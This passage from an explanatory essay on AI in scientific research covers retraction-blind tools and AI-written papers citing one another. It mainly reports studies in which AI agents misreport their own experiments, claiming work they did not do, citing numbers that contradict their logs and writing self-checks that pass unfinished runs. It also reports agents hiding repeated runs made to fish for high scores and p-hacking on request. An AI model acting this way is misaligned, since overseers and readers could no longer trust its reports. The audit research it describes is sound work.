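Consensus still missed the remaining five, and the magazine doesn't explain why. Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch told the magazine that no one has the resources to build a comprehensive database of retractions, because people have to check the entries by hand. Publishers also label retracted papers in different ways, and authors leave copies on other websites. Many of these problems have engineering solutions. Tay recommends filtering out retracted papers by default, labelling them with ordinary code instead of relying on the language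 model, and extracting the identifier from every uploaded PDF so that the system can look up the paper.

If a tool filters out retracted papers, a user who asks about one by name may not learn that the journal retracted it. A better design keeps the record and attaches the retraction notice.

### Findings that failed but stayed in print

Most findings that fail to replicate are never retracted, so looking up retraction notices won't catch them, and many negative results are never published. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that AI systems that do research inherit this bias toward positive results and make it worse. The paper defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. The paper's rough estimates are 0.60 for drug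 discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

The gap is well established, but its size is less certain. The 36% comes from the 2015 psychology project and probably understates how many findings are true, because a real effect can fail to replicate. Using SCORE's 49% instead would make the gap 0.43.

Chauhan then describes three stages at which an AI pipeline could widen the gap. A search for a hypothesis tends to return papers that support it, because abstracts often leave out negative findings. The language model turns mixed evidence into a confident summary. An automated reviewer then favors fluent, novel and positive claims, and its choices determine which ideas the system pursues. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a product of about 2.18. More cautious values of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 give 1.52.

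Chauhan says these multipliers are assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a working system. The definition also requires each to be at least 1, so the model can't represent a stage that reduces bias, such as a search specifically for failed replications. The support for the stages is uneven. For the second stage, Chauhan cites a study in which AI summaries of research were nearly five times as likely as human ones to broaden the original claims. For the third stage, the main evidence is that AI judges favour longer answers and whichever answer comes first, but neither is a preference for positive results.

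Chauhan uses ego depletion as an example. Asked for ways to improve self-control, an AI system might retrieve the many favourable studies, overlook the 2016 replication by 23 laboratories, and propose "AI-optimised" treatments for an effect that may not exist. Chauhan didn't test this on any system. It is also a fairly easy case, since the replication is famous and an assistant that searches the web would have a good chance of finding it. Claims whose only failed tests are unpublished are harder, because no search can retrieve those tests. This is why Chauhan wants researchers to record null results in a form that AI systems can read.

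### AI systems that cite one another

The most worrying part of Chauhan's argument is about AI systems that use AI-written papers as sources. Several systems may draw on the same biased literature and reach the same false conclusion. A later system then counts their papers as separate evidence, which Chauhan calls ghost evidence. In a variant called replication laundering, one system makes a claim, a second cites it, and the claim is then treated as confirmed although nobody has run a new experiment.

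A reader who counts repeated citations as independent evidence could become too confident in a claim. Suppose the reader gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, and a fair test supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. If three papers report independent tests that support the claim, the reader should raise that chance to about 98%. If the second and third papers only repeat the first paper's result, the chance should stay at the 80% reached after the first test, but the reference list looks the same in both cases.

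Parts of this loop have happened. In early 2024, researchers invented an illness called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. The preprints' lead author had a name that translates as "lying loser". Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots then began to present the illness as real. So a few unreviewed documents were enough to get a false claim into AI answers. Chauhan also cites invented references in accepted conference papers. These references show that AI errors can enter the literature, but not that other AI systems later treat them as independent support. Chauhan concedes that there is no direct evidence yet of replication laundering.

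Human researchers also repeat claims from one another's introductions without checking where they came from, but AI would do it faster and produce more papers that share an origin. This repetition is easier to prevent if AI-written papers record where their claims come from. A program could then trace each supporting citation back to the data and count the experiments behind a claim instead of the papers that repeat it. Without such records, someone would have to read every paper in the chain.

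### The case for automatic checking

Software could also spread corrections much better than ever before. Human authors rarely recheck their references, so the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *RetractoBot* automatically emails them when a journal retracts a paper they have cited. *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, describes a randomised trial of whether these emails reduce later citations of the retracted papers.

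Developers can require an AI pipeline to look up every reference before it writes, again before it submits the paper, and every week afterwards, so that noticing a retraction doesn't depend on anyone reading an email. They can extend the check to the references of those references, which few people would do by hand. The same check would run on obscure and famous papers, which would remove the advantage that publicity gives in the memory tests. If the developers find a gap in the check, they can fix it for all future papers at once, whereas a journal that wants more careful authors has to persuade them individually.

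The same approach could work for failed replications, but there is much less data on them, since libraries such as FORRT's cover only a small part of the literature. A replication record also needs more interpretation than a retraction notice. A program can warn that a replication failed, but a person or a better program still has to judge whether the failure refutes the claim that the new paper relies on.

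How others test AI systems will partly determine whether developers build these checks. Chauhan proposes a score equal to 1 minus the share of supporting citations that refer to retracted work without a warning. Retractions are so rare that a system that ignored them could often score about 0.998 on ordinary topics. The test would have to use subjects with many retracted papers, such as microRNAs in cancer, to distinguish systems that check for retractions from those that don't.

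## Audits of papers written by AI agents

An AI system that avoids every retracted source can still misreport its own experiments. Outsiders have trouble detecting misreporting by human authors because they see the paper and perhaps some data, but not the work in between. AI agents, which are models that run code and use other software over many steps, record most of that work in their files. Several teams have now compared agents' papers with what the agents did.

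### Fifteen follow-up studies

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine AI agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers that an agent could do entirely on a computer and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into detailed instructions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits.

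Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the full list of conditions, internet access and a powerful computer, and had no time limit. If an agent stopped without judging the paper complete, the team restarted it to review and improve its work, for up to five rounds.

An AI system, GPT-6 Astra, then judged each paper on integrity, completeness and sufficiency. Integrity means that the paper describes the work honestly, for example by reporting numbers that match the logs. Completeness means that the agent has supplied everything the task required. Sufficiency means that the work meets the scientist's conditions for success. To pass a test, a paper had to meet every criterion in it. The judge inspected each paper together with its code and logs and graded it four times. A criterion counted as met if the judge marked it as met in at least three of the four gradings.

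None of the 135 papers passed all three tests, and 114 failed the integrity test. GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, passed it on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. None of the other six agents' papers passed it. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

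Requiring a paper to meet every integrity criterion is a harsh test. Each paper faced about 18 criteria, so an agent with a 95% chance of meeting each one independently would meet them all only about 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore also counted papers that met at least 90% of the criteria. This raised GPT-6 Astra's count to 13 papers and the next two agents' counts to 9 each. The other six agents still had none, so the strict threshold does not explain their results.

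The other two tests, completeness and sufficiency, are less informative about trustworthiness. Only one paper was complete, largely because 128 lacked required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation. All 135 failed on sufficiency, and 83 missed the scientific targets. But some promising directions don't work out, and a human scientist might have missed the same targets. Lee and colleagues did not have people attempt the tasks, so there is no human score to compare. Integrity matters more to our doctor, because a failed experiment doesn't mislead readers if the paper reports it honestly.

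The results also differ sharply between successive models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 never passed the integrity test, but Opus 5.5 passed it 4 times. Passes by OpenAI's agents rose from 6 to 11. Any overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on which models the study included.

### Agents checking their own work

To find out why the papers fell short, Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently, either by treating a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or by accepting a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, the agent reported that it had missed a requirement instead of trying to meet it. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier. Lee and colleagues write that the 64 runs cover all nine agents, but also that they were drawn from 105 papers, which is the output of only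 seven agents. The sample may therefore leave out the two newest agents.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings each, but its program for launching the experiments included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the first, so it couldn't detect the missing ones. It reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews, so those reviews didn't catch the error either. Comparing the completed runs with the original plan would have exposed the gap.

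Agents can also find real faults in their own papers and then fail to fix them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished conference submissions, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. According to R&D World, one agent reviewed its own paper over ten rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but largely failed to fix them. Its reviews mostly ended in "weak reject", whereas the experts rejected the work outright. The agent also relied too heavily on its most lenient review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited that tool in its final report.

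Better error detection would solve only part of the problem. An agent that knows about a flaw still has to abandon days of work or state the flaw prominently, and Liebig's attacks on his critics suggest that people find this difficult too. An agent has no reputation to defend as Liebig did, but it is instructed to produce a finished paper, so admitting that its approach has failed may look like failing the task.

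### How far the failure rate depends on the judge

Lee and colleagues checked the AI judge that produced the figure of 114 failures by comparing its verdicts with those of the scientists, who each read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own paper. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had achieved the research goal, and the judge agreed with all of them. The scientists also listed 133 major weaknesses. The grading criteria covered about 97% of these on average, and the judge agreed with the scientist on about 80% of those covered.

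This comparison shows that the judge misses few of the faults experts notice. It doesn't show how often the judge reports faults that aren't there, because the team compared it only with the experts' criticisms. None of the questions were about integrity either, which a scientist can hardly assess from a paper without its logs.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested its integrity verdicts by having a second AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers. The second judge used the same instructions and criteria but different software for reading the files. The first judge had passed 6 of these papers on integrity. The second passed 12, reversing seven of the first judge's fails and one of its passes. If the two judges disagreed at the same rates across the whole benchmark, the second would fail roughly 85 papers instead of 114. This estimate is rough because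 the sample is small, but it shows how uncertain the absolute failure rate is.

Both judges ranked the groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. The second judge, an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which may reflect bias, but its leniency did not differ between groups by a statistically significant amount. The first judge is an OpenAI model and OpenAI's agents did best, so it is reassuring that a rival company's model ranked them the same way. Nobody has checked the disputed criteria to find out which judge is right more often.

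### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found little sign of the most blatant kind of fabrication, in which an agent types results directly into its code, although commentary on such audits tends to describe the failures as fabrication. Across the benchmark, papers failed only 1% of the criteria that checked for this, compared with 52% of those on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced. A typical failure was a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

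Annotators then searched the agents' files for 256 numbers from 18 papers, 211 of which were results rather than settings. They found the right source for 158 of the results. Another 47 appeared in the files only for a different experiment, metric or run, and the annotators found no source for the other 6. Unsupported numbers made up roughly a quarter to a third of all results. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers exist in the agent's files but belong to a different experiment, metric or run.

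Some of these errors are plainly mix-ups. One agent reported the accuracy of the method it was trying to beat as the accuracy of its own method, and another gave the result of a single run as the average of three. But 81% may overstate the share of mix-ups, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. When the team changed the last digits of real results, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry somewhere in the files. In one paper, an agent reported that its method multiplied the number of certain quantum operations by 1.57. This was counted as a misattributed number because it matched a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, but it is hard to believe that the agent took its result from there.

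A misattributed number misleads the reader as much as an invented one, but it is easier to correct because the right value is already in the files, whereas an invented result requires a new experiment. Misattribution is also easier to prevent. If a program inserts each number into the paper from the results file, the agent can't retype it in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think this would remove most of the misattribution they observed.

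### A program that traces numbers

Searching the files for a reported number is a poor test, because almost any number appears somewhere in them. In samples from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. They therefore wrote a program that also tests whether the number belongs to the result the paper describes. The program uses no AI model and works as follows.

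1. It extracts each number from the paper, along with the surrounding words or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit.
2. It lists every number in the agent's result files, along with the labels attached to it. It ignores the agent's code, notes and drafts, because a number written there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
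3. It finds the entries that round to the number in the paper, and sets aside those from large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores each remaining entry by how many words its labels share with the text around the number in the paper.
5. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values made by changing the last digits slightly. If a decoy scores as well as the real number, the match may be a coincidence.
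6. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats all ten decoys.

The score is *s* = *k*/√(*mn*), where *m* is how many different words surround the number in the paper, *k* is how many of those words also appear in the entry's labels, and *n* is how many different words the two contain together. If a sentence has nine relevant words and an entry has four, with three shared, then *n* is 10 and the score is 3/√90, or about 0.32. Long, general labels that overlap with many sentences increase *n* and so lower the score.

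One agent wrote that the half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The program found the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", gave it a score of 0.38 and certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the number. The annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

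Of the 85 numbers that the program certified in the labelled samples, the annotators had traced 78, or 92%, to the right source. But it certified only about 23% of all results. In a paper with 100 results, about 21 of the 23 certified results would be correctly sourced, and so would between 44 and 55 of the other 77, judging by the two samples. The lack of a certificate therefore doesn't mean a number is false, and someone still has to check the uncertified ones.

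An AI model can do some of that checking. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the correctly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. The model and the program agreed in accepting 52 of the numbers that the team hadn't used to tune the program, and 51 of those were correct. The two evidently make somewhat different mistakes, so it helps to use both.

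The program's results also suggest that the benchmark's judge missed some problems. The table shows the judge's results for each agent and the share of numbers the program could certify in the 99 papers it could process.

| Agent | Papers that passed integrity (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Numbers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 14% |
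| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 met about as many integrity criteria as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the program could certify far fewer of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge probably checked only the main results, since it had just two or three criteria per paper on tracing numbers. They haven't labelled enough of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers to confirm this. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain because it is based on only four papers.

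Certification shows that a number came from the experiment the paper describes, but the experiment may still have been badly designed.

### Choices the paper leaves out

A paper can report every number accurately and still mislead readers by leaving out how the agent obtained them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems for this problem, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. The researchers invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes, so that the underlying models could not have seen the answers in training.

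In one experiment, researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong. An honest method could then score no more than about 80% or 70%, and a higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test answers. They found no cases of this. But one Agent Laboratory run scored 71% where the limit was 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run, the system had made up its own dataset to save time. Neither run's paper mentioned what the system had done. The AI Scientist did similar things in five runs and sometimes failed to disclose them.

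The AI Scientist also tended to choose easy datasets. When Luo and colleagues offered it 20 datasets without showing it the scores of earlier methods, 18% of its choices came from the easiest group. When they included those scores, which were higher on the easier datasets, that share rose to 47%. When deciding what to report, both systems also favoured experiments with good results on the final test data, even if those experiments had done poorly before that. Test data is supposed to show how a finished method performs on new cases, and it can't do that if the system has used it to choose which experiments to report.

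These systems relied on models from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still report selectively. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better technique for training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. The best result achieved only 15% of the improvement in a recent human paper that the models hadn't seen. Both agents then repeated almost identical training runs and submitted the ones that happened to score highest. Even if a method has no effect, the best of ten such runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

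The agents' notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its paper, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also presented familiar ideas as new. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but either way people had to check every result. The agents knew that a high score was the goal, so the test may have encouraged this behaviour more than an open-ended project would. Human researchers who need a publishable result face a similar temptation.

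Earlier audits of The AI Scientist found more basic faults. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their system often implements its main idea incorrectly, makes experimental errors and cites papers inaccurately. An independent 2025 evaluation by Joeran Beel and others, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite, found numerical results that were invented and conclusions that the experiments did not support.

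### Steering the analysis

The person running an agent can also influence its conclusion. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets using four AI models. One question was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Some agents received neutral instructions. Others were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and others were told to look for analyses that supported it. The most extreme instructions encouraged p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

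Agents given the most extreme instructions supported the hypothesis far more often than agents that had read it was implausible. The gap was 34 percentage points for one dataset, 66 for another, and in between for the third. Describing the hypothesis as plausible made only a modest difference. When an agent p-hacks on request, the results can still look respectable. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected 57% of those under the most extreme instructions, compared with 23% under neutral ones. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it, because many of the remaining analyses were individually defensible.

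*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes how such a gap can develop during an analysis. Agents assigned opposing views, such as for and against immigration, got almost identical results in the first round. They then tried increasingly different analyses and tended to report the ones that suited their views. Two agents found essentially the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent concluded that immigration reduces support, while the other attributed the association to differences between countries and kept adjusting its analysis. Agents may also cling to a theory that nobody assigned to them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 position paper in which Eulig argues that AI scientists sometimes defend general claims that their own data contradict.

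Peirce's rule that researchers should decide what to test before looking at the data is a partial defence. Bertran and colleagues fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate in advance, but the agents still had enough freedom to reach opposite conclusions. The researchers recommend publishing the exact instructions given to the agent, along with the results of many alternative analyses, which AI can produce quickly. When they gave agents the documented method of one human team from an earlier study of the referee data, the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the team's undocumented choices made little difference.

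### Are human papers any better?

Auditors have rarely been able to apply the same tests to human papers, so most comparisons are rough. The program statcheck recalculated about 250,000 reported results in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues. The benchmark's judge found at least one integrity failure in 84% of the agents' papers. But the judge had many more ways to find a fault, because it could compare each paper with everything in the agent's files, while statcheck only tests whether the numbers in a paper agree with one another.

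Human work does worse on a stricter test. Teams that tried to reproduce recent articles in *Psychological Science* from the raw data fully succeeded with only 28%. The test also required complete success, but a failure may mean that the authors left out a step rather than that they described it falsely.

Humans given the same data also disagree about what it shows. Bertran and colleagues recount that in the original study of the referee data, 20 of 29 teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. The teams' prior beliefs were not strongly associated with their results. Similarly, merely telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible had a small effect.

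*Into the Unknown* contains a mismatch of the kind that it penalises, and an agent that submitted the same text might well have failed its integrity test. The discussion of running times calls GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent with papers that passed that test, but the main results list three such agents. The discussion also gives DeepSeek's score on the scientists' criteria as 52.55%, while the main results give 51.76%. These statements are probably left over from an earlier version that covered seven agents instead of nine, and they don't affect the conclusions.

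The available figures don't show how much less reliable agents' papers are than human ones. In 68 of 135 papers, agents claimed to have done work they hadn't done. This seems worse than ordinary carelessness, and it would be surprising if half of human papers contained such claims. Researchers could check by giving the same judge the complete working files of some human projects.

### What logs make possible

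Few human projects could supply such files. A psychologist who deletes six participants from a spreadsheet may leave no record of it and may not remember the reason a year later. When an agent excludes participants, the software running it can save the command, the time and the result. With records like these, auditors could count the training runs behind a paper and see which results the agent had left out.

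Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help an AI model detect the faults they had studied. With only the finished papers, the model classified 51% of cases correctly, hardly better than chance. When it also had the logs and code, it classified 74% correctly. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research done by AI systems.

Logs can also help investigators find other papers that need the same correction. If an agent's error came from a faulty line of code, they can search for that line in every other project by the same pipeline. With human authors, investigators usually have to ask each one what they did.

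But records are useful only if someone keeps them and can process them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program couldn't handle 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because the files were too large or took too long to search. Logs are better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, and an agent searching for a favorable result won't always record that it is doing so.

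In laboratory research, the records are complete only for the work done on a computer. In the doctor's example, they could show every image of liver cells that the AI system excluded and the results before it excluded them, but not that someone had put the wrong drug in a dish before imaging began.

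## Trials of AI as a checker of research

Logs, data and code help correct errors only if someone goes through them, and few people have the time. AI systems could do much of this work. The easiest task is rerunning a paper's code to see whether it gives the published numbers. Finding mistakes in the research is harder, and predicting whether a result would hold up on new data is harder still.

### Reproducing results

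In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) tested a reproduction workflow on 384 quantitative political science papers published in three leading journals between 2010 and 2025. A language model, Claude, directs the work, interpreting error messages and choosing among fixed repairs. Ordinary statistical code does all the calculations, so the model cannot make up a result. The workflow records every regression coefficient that a paper's code produces, rounds it to the number of decimal places used in the paper, and looks for it in the main tables.

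Of the papers, 109 had no posted files and 24 others depended on restricted data. The workflow fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251, or 94%, including ten whose coding errors it first had to repair. The median paper took less than ten minutes. Missing files were the main obstacle, which journals can reduce with rules on sharing data and code. Xu and Yang estimate that the fully reproducible share of these journals' papers rose from 30% to 80% after the journals adopted such rules.

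The workflow doesn't compare figures or standard errors. It could also match a coefficient by coincidence. Coincidental matches were common when auditors searched AI agents' files for reported numbers, but they are less likely here because the workflow searches only regression output and uses each coefficient once. More importantly, a paper whose code contains a mistake will usually still reproduce perfectly.

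*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which the Institute for Replication assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Human-only teams had no AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. In AI-led teams, ChatGPT had to do the work, and the researchers could not read the article or look at the code and data themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a social science paper, search for coding errors and propose further checks.

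| Type of team | Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33 | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 35 | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 35 | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The 37% figure is out of date. The teams worked in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call the figure a lower bound. The result for AI-assisted teams may stay relevant for longer. People with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as people without it. They may have read the code less carefully because they expected ChatGPT to check it, but the trial didn't establish the reason. The trial also found no evidence that teams using AI reported more false errors, though many AI-led teams reported no errors.

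Other tests show how quickly AI systems have improved. In July 2025, *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could rate the reproducibility of social science papers on a four-point scale. The best agent was right 21.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. By June 2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treated CORE-Bench, another reproduction benchmark, as too easy to separate the best agents.

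Agents do much worse when they have to write the analysis code themselves. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had language models reanalyse the data behind papers from SCORE, the large replication project. The models reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases but recovered the size of the effect in only 24%. Even SCORE's own researchers got exactly the published result less than half of the time when they had to write new code, according to The New York Times.

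When an AI agent's result doesn't match a paper's, the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) traced agents' failures both to the agents' errors and to papers that didn't describe their methods fully. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that Faraday, an AI agent for replicating papers, failed on several papers whose results its developers are confident were sound, so they don't treat its failures as evidence against the original research.

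### Finding errors

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured the share of known errors in policy evaluation papers that AI models found. The best models of February 2026 found five in six, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in the part of the test with one error per paper. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. Results in medicine may be similar. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that language models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%.

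Real papers don't come with a complete list of their errors. The economist Michael Wiebe found a series of errors in a 2021 study of how clusters of inventors affect innovation, and correcting them undermined its conclusions. He then gave the materials to two versions of ChatGPT and to Refine, a tool for checking academic work. According to City Journal, the tools caught several of the errors, including a key coding error, but missed many others. Wiebe didn't test how often they reported errors that weren't there.

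False alarms are harder to measure than hits, because an expert has to examine each reported error. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes a study in which a checker based on GPT-5 reported at least one objective error in 99.2% of papers from leading AI conferences and journals, and 4.7 per paper on average. More than half were mistakes in mathematics or formulas. Many of these may be real, since long papers do contain slips. About 31% of the papers from the NeurIPS conference had an error that could affect how readers interpret the results, a figure more useful to someone deciding what to read.

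Astrophysicists had a worse experience. In November 2026, a widely shared audit that used Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 major errors in published papers. The audit covered about 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most were only screened for signs such as plagiarism and chatbot text. The 872 errors came from a closer check of 659 papers, an average of more than one per paper. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, examined a few of them for Durrett. The first on the list concerned a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and found that the AI's correction gave too much weight to a calibration that the field generally avoids. A few cases can't establish a false-alarm rate, but they show that the audit sometimes applied the label "major error" wrongly.

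The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had much better results using AI to check a few dozen papers, as described in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a proof in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a section that had been in doubt for some time. Mathematics suits this kind of checking because a specialist can usually tell whether a step is valid by reading it. An astrophysicist may have to judge whether an approximation is good enough, and the AI system and the specialist can disagree about this without either making a mistake.

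*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a test of an AI agent on 20 published studies based on SEER, a US cancer registry. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the individual claims. The system then tried other reasonable analyses of 579 fully reproduced findings and flagged 55 of them for experts. The experts examined ten and concluded that nine of the flags didn't reveal a consequential problem and one possibly did.

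### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and a checker flags 90% of those papers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 18 faulty papers and 98 sound ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. The table shows what happens if one of these figures changes.

| Papers with a serious error | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Papers flagged per 1,000 | Flags that are right |
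|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 116 | 16% |
| 2% | 99% | 10% | 118 | 17% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 260 | 69% |

Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% makes most of the flags worth reading, while raising the hit rate from 90% to 99% hardly helps the person reviewing them. Since a 99% hit rate doesn't by itself make a checker useful, developers should publish both figures. The last row also shows that the same checker's flags are more likely to be correct when more of the papers it examines contain errors. A flag on a paper from a careless AI pipeline therefore deserves more attention than the same flag on a paper from a journal that already verifies code.

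The cancer-registry study looks much like the first row. If one flag in ten is right, the 55 flags include five or six consequential problems, about 1% of the 579 findings. That proportion comes from only ten cases, so the true one could be quite different. Reading 55 findings is still far less work than reading 579, provided the experts know that most of the flags will be wrong. The danger is that someone publishes the list before the experts have read it.

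For our doctor, who wants to know whether to rely on a paper, missed errors matter more than false alarms. In the first row, only two of the 884 papers the checker leaves unflagged contain a serious error. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of such an error from 2% to about 0.2%, if the hit rate holds for the kinds of error this paper might contain. But a checker that flags 99.2% of papers gives the doctor almost no clean results.

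### Predicting replication

DARPA funded SCORE partly in the hope that AI could score each published claim on how likely it was to hold up. Human experts who predicted the outcomes of 132 SCORE replications were right about three-quarters of the time, The New York Times reports. About half of SCORE's findings replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The AI systems used several approaches, including simulated prediction markets and analysis of a paper's arguments. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that these systems came modestly close to the overall pattern of human judgements but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't.

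Newer systems do somewhat better. In a public contest, teams estimated the probability that each claim would replicate successfully. The organisers graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 teams' best models did in the second, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. The typical model still seems less accurate than the SCORE experts, who were right about three-quarters of the time, though the comparison is rough because the experts judged different claims.

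Predicting which findings will replicate may not require AI. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared a simple measure based on statistical power with prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the outcomes. Across 70 studies, both predicted replication well, but the markets were too optimistic. AI forecasters should therefore have to outperform this simple measure, not just chance.

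Replication forecasts are the main example in Lee's warning about marks of credibility taken out of context. A 2020 machine-learning model trained on 96 psychology studies predicted the results of 317 other replications with 65% to 78% accuracy. It was trained on the replication teams' own verdicts, by which 39% of the findings in the original project had replicated. When the original and new data are pooled, 68% of that project's findings hold up. The model's output is labeled "replicability", but the model was not trained to predict whether the total evidence supports a claim, which is what a policymaker may want to know.

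Modestly accurate forecasts could still help a replication project choose what to test. They are a poor reason to disbelieve a particular paper, because they aren't based on new evidence.

### AI systems checking each other

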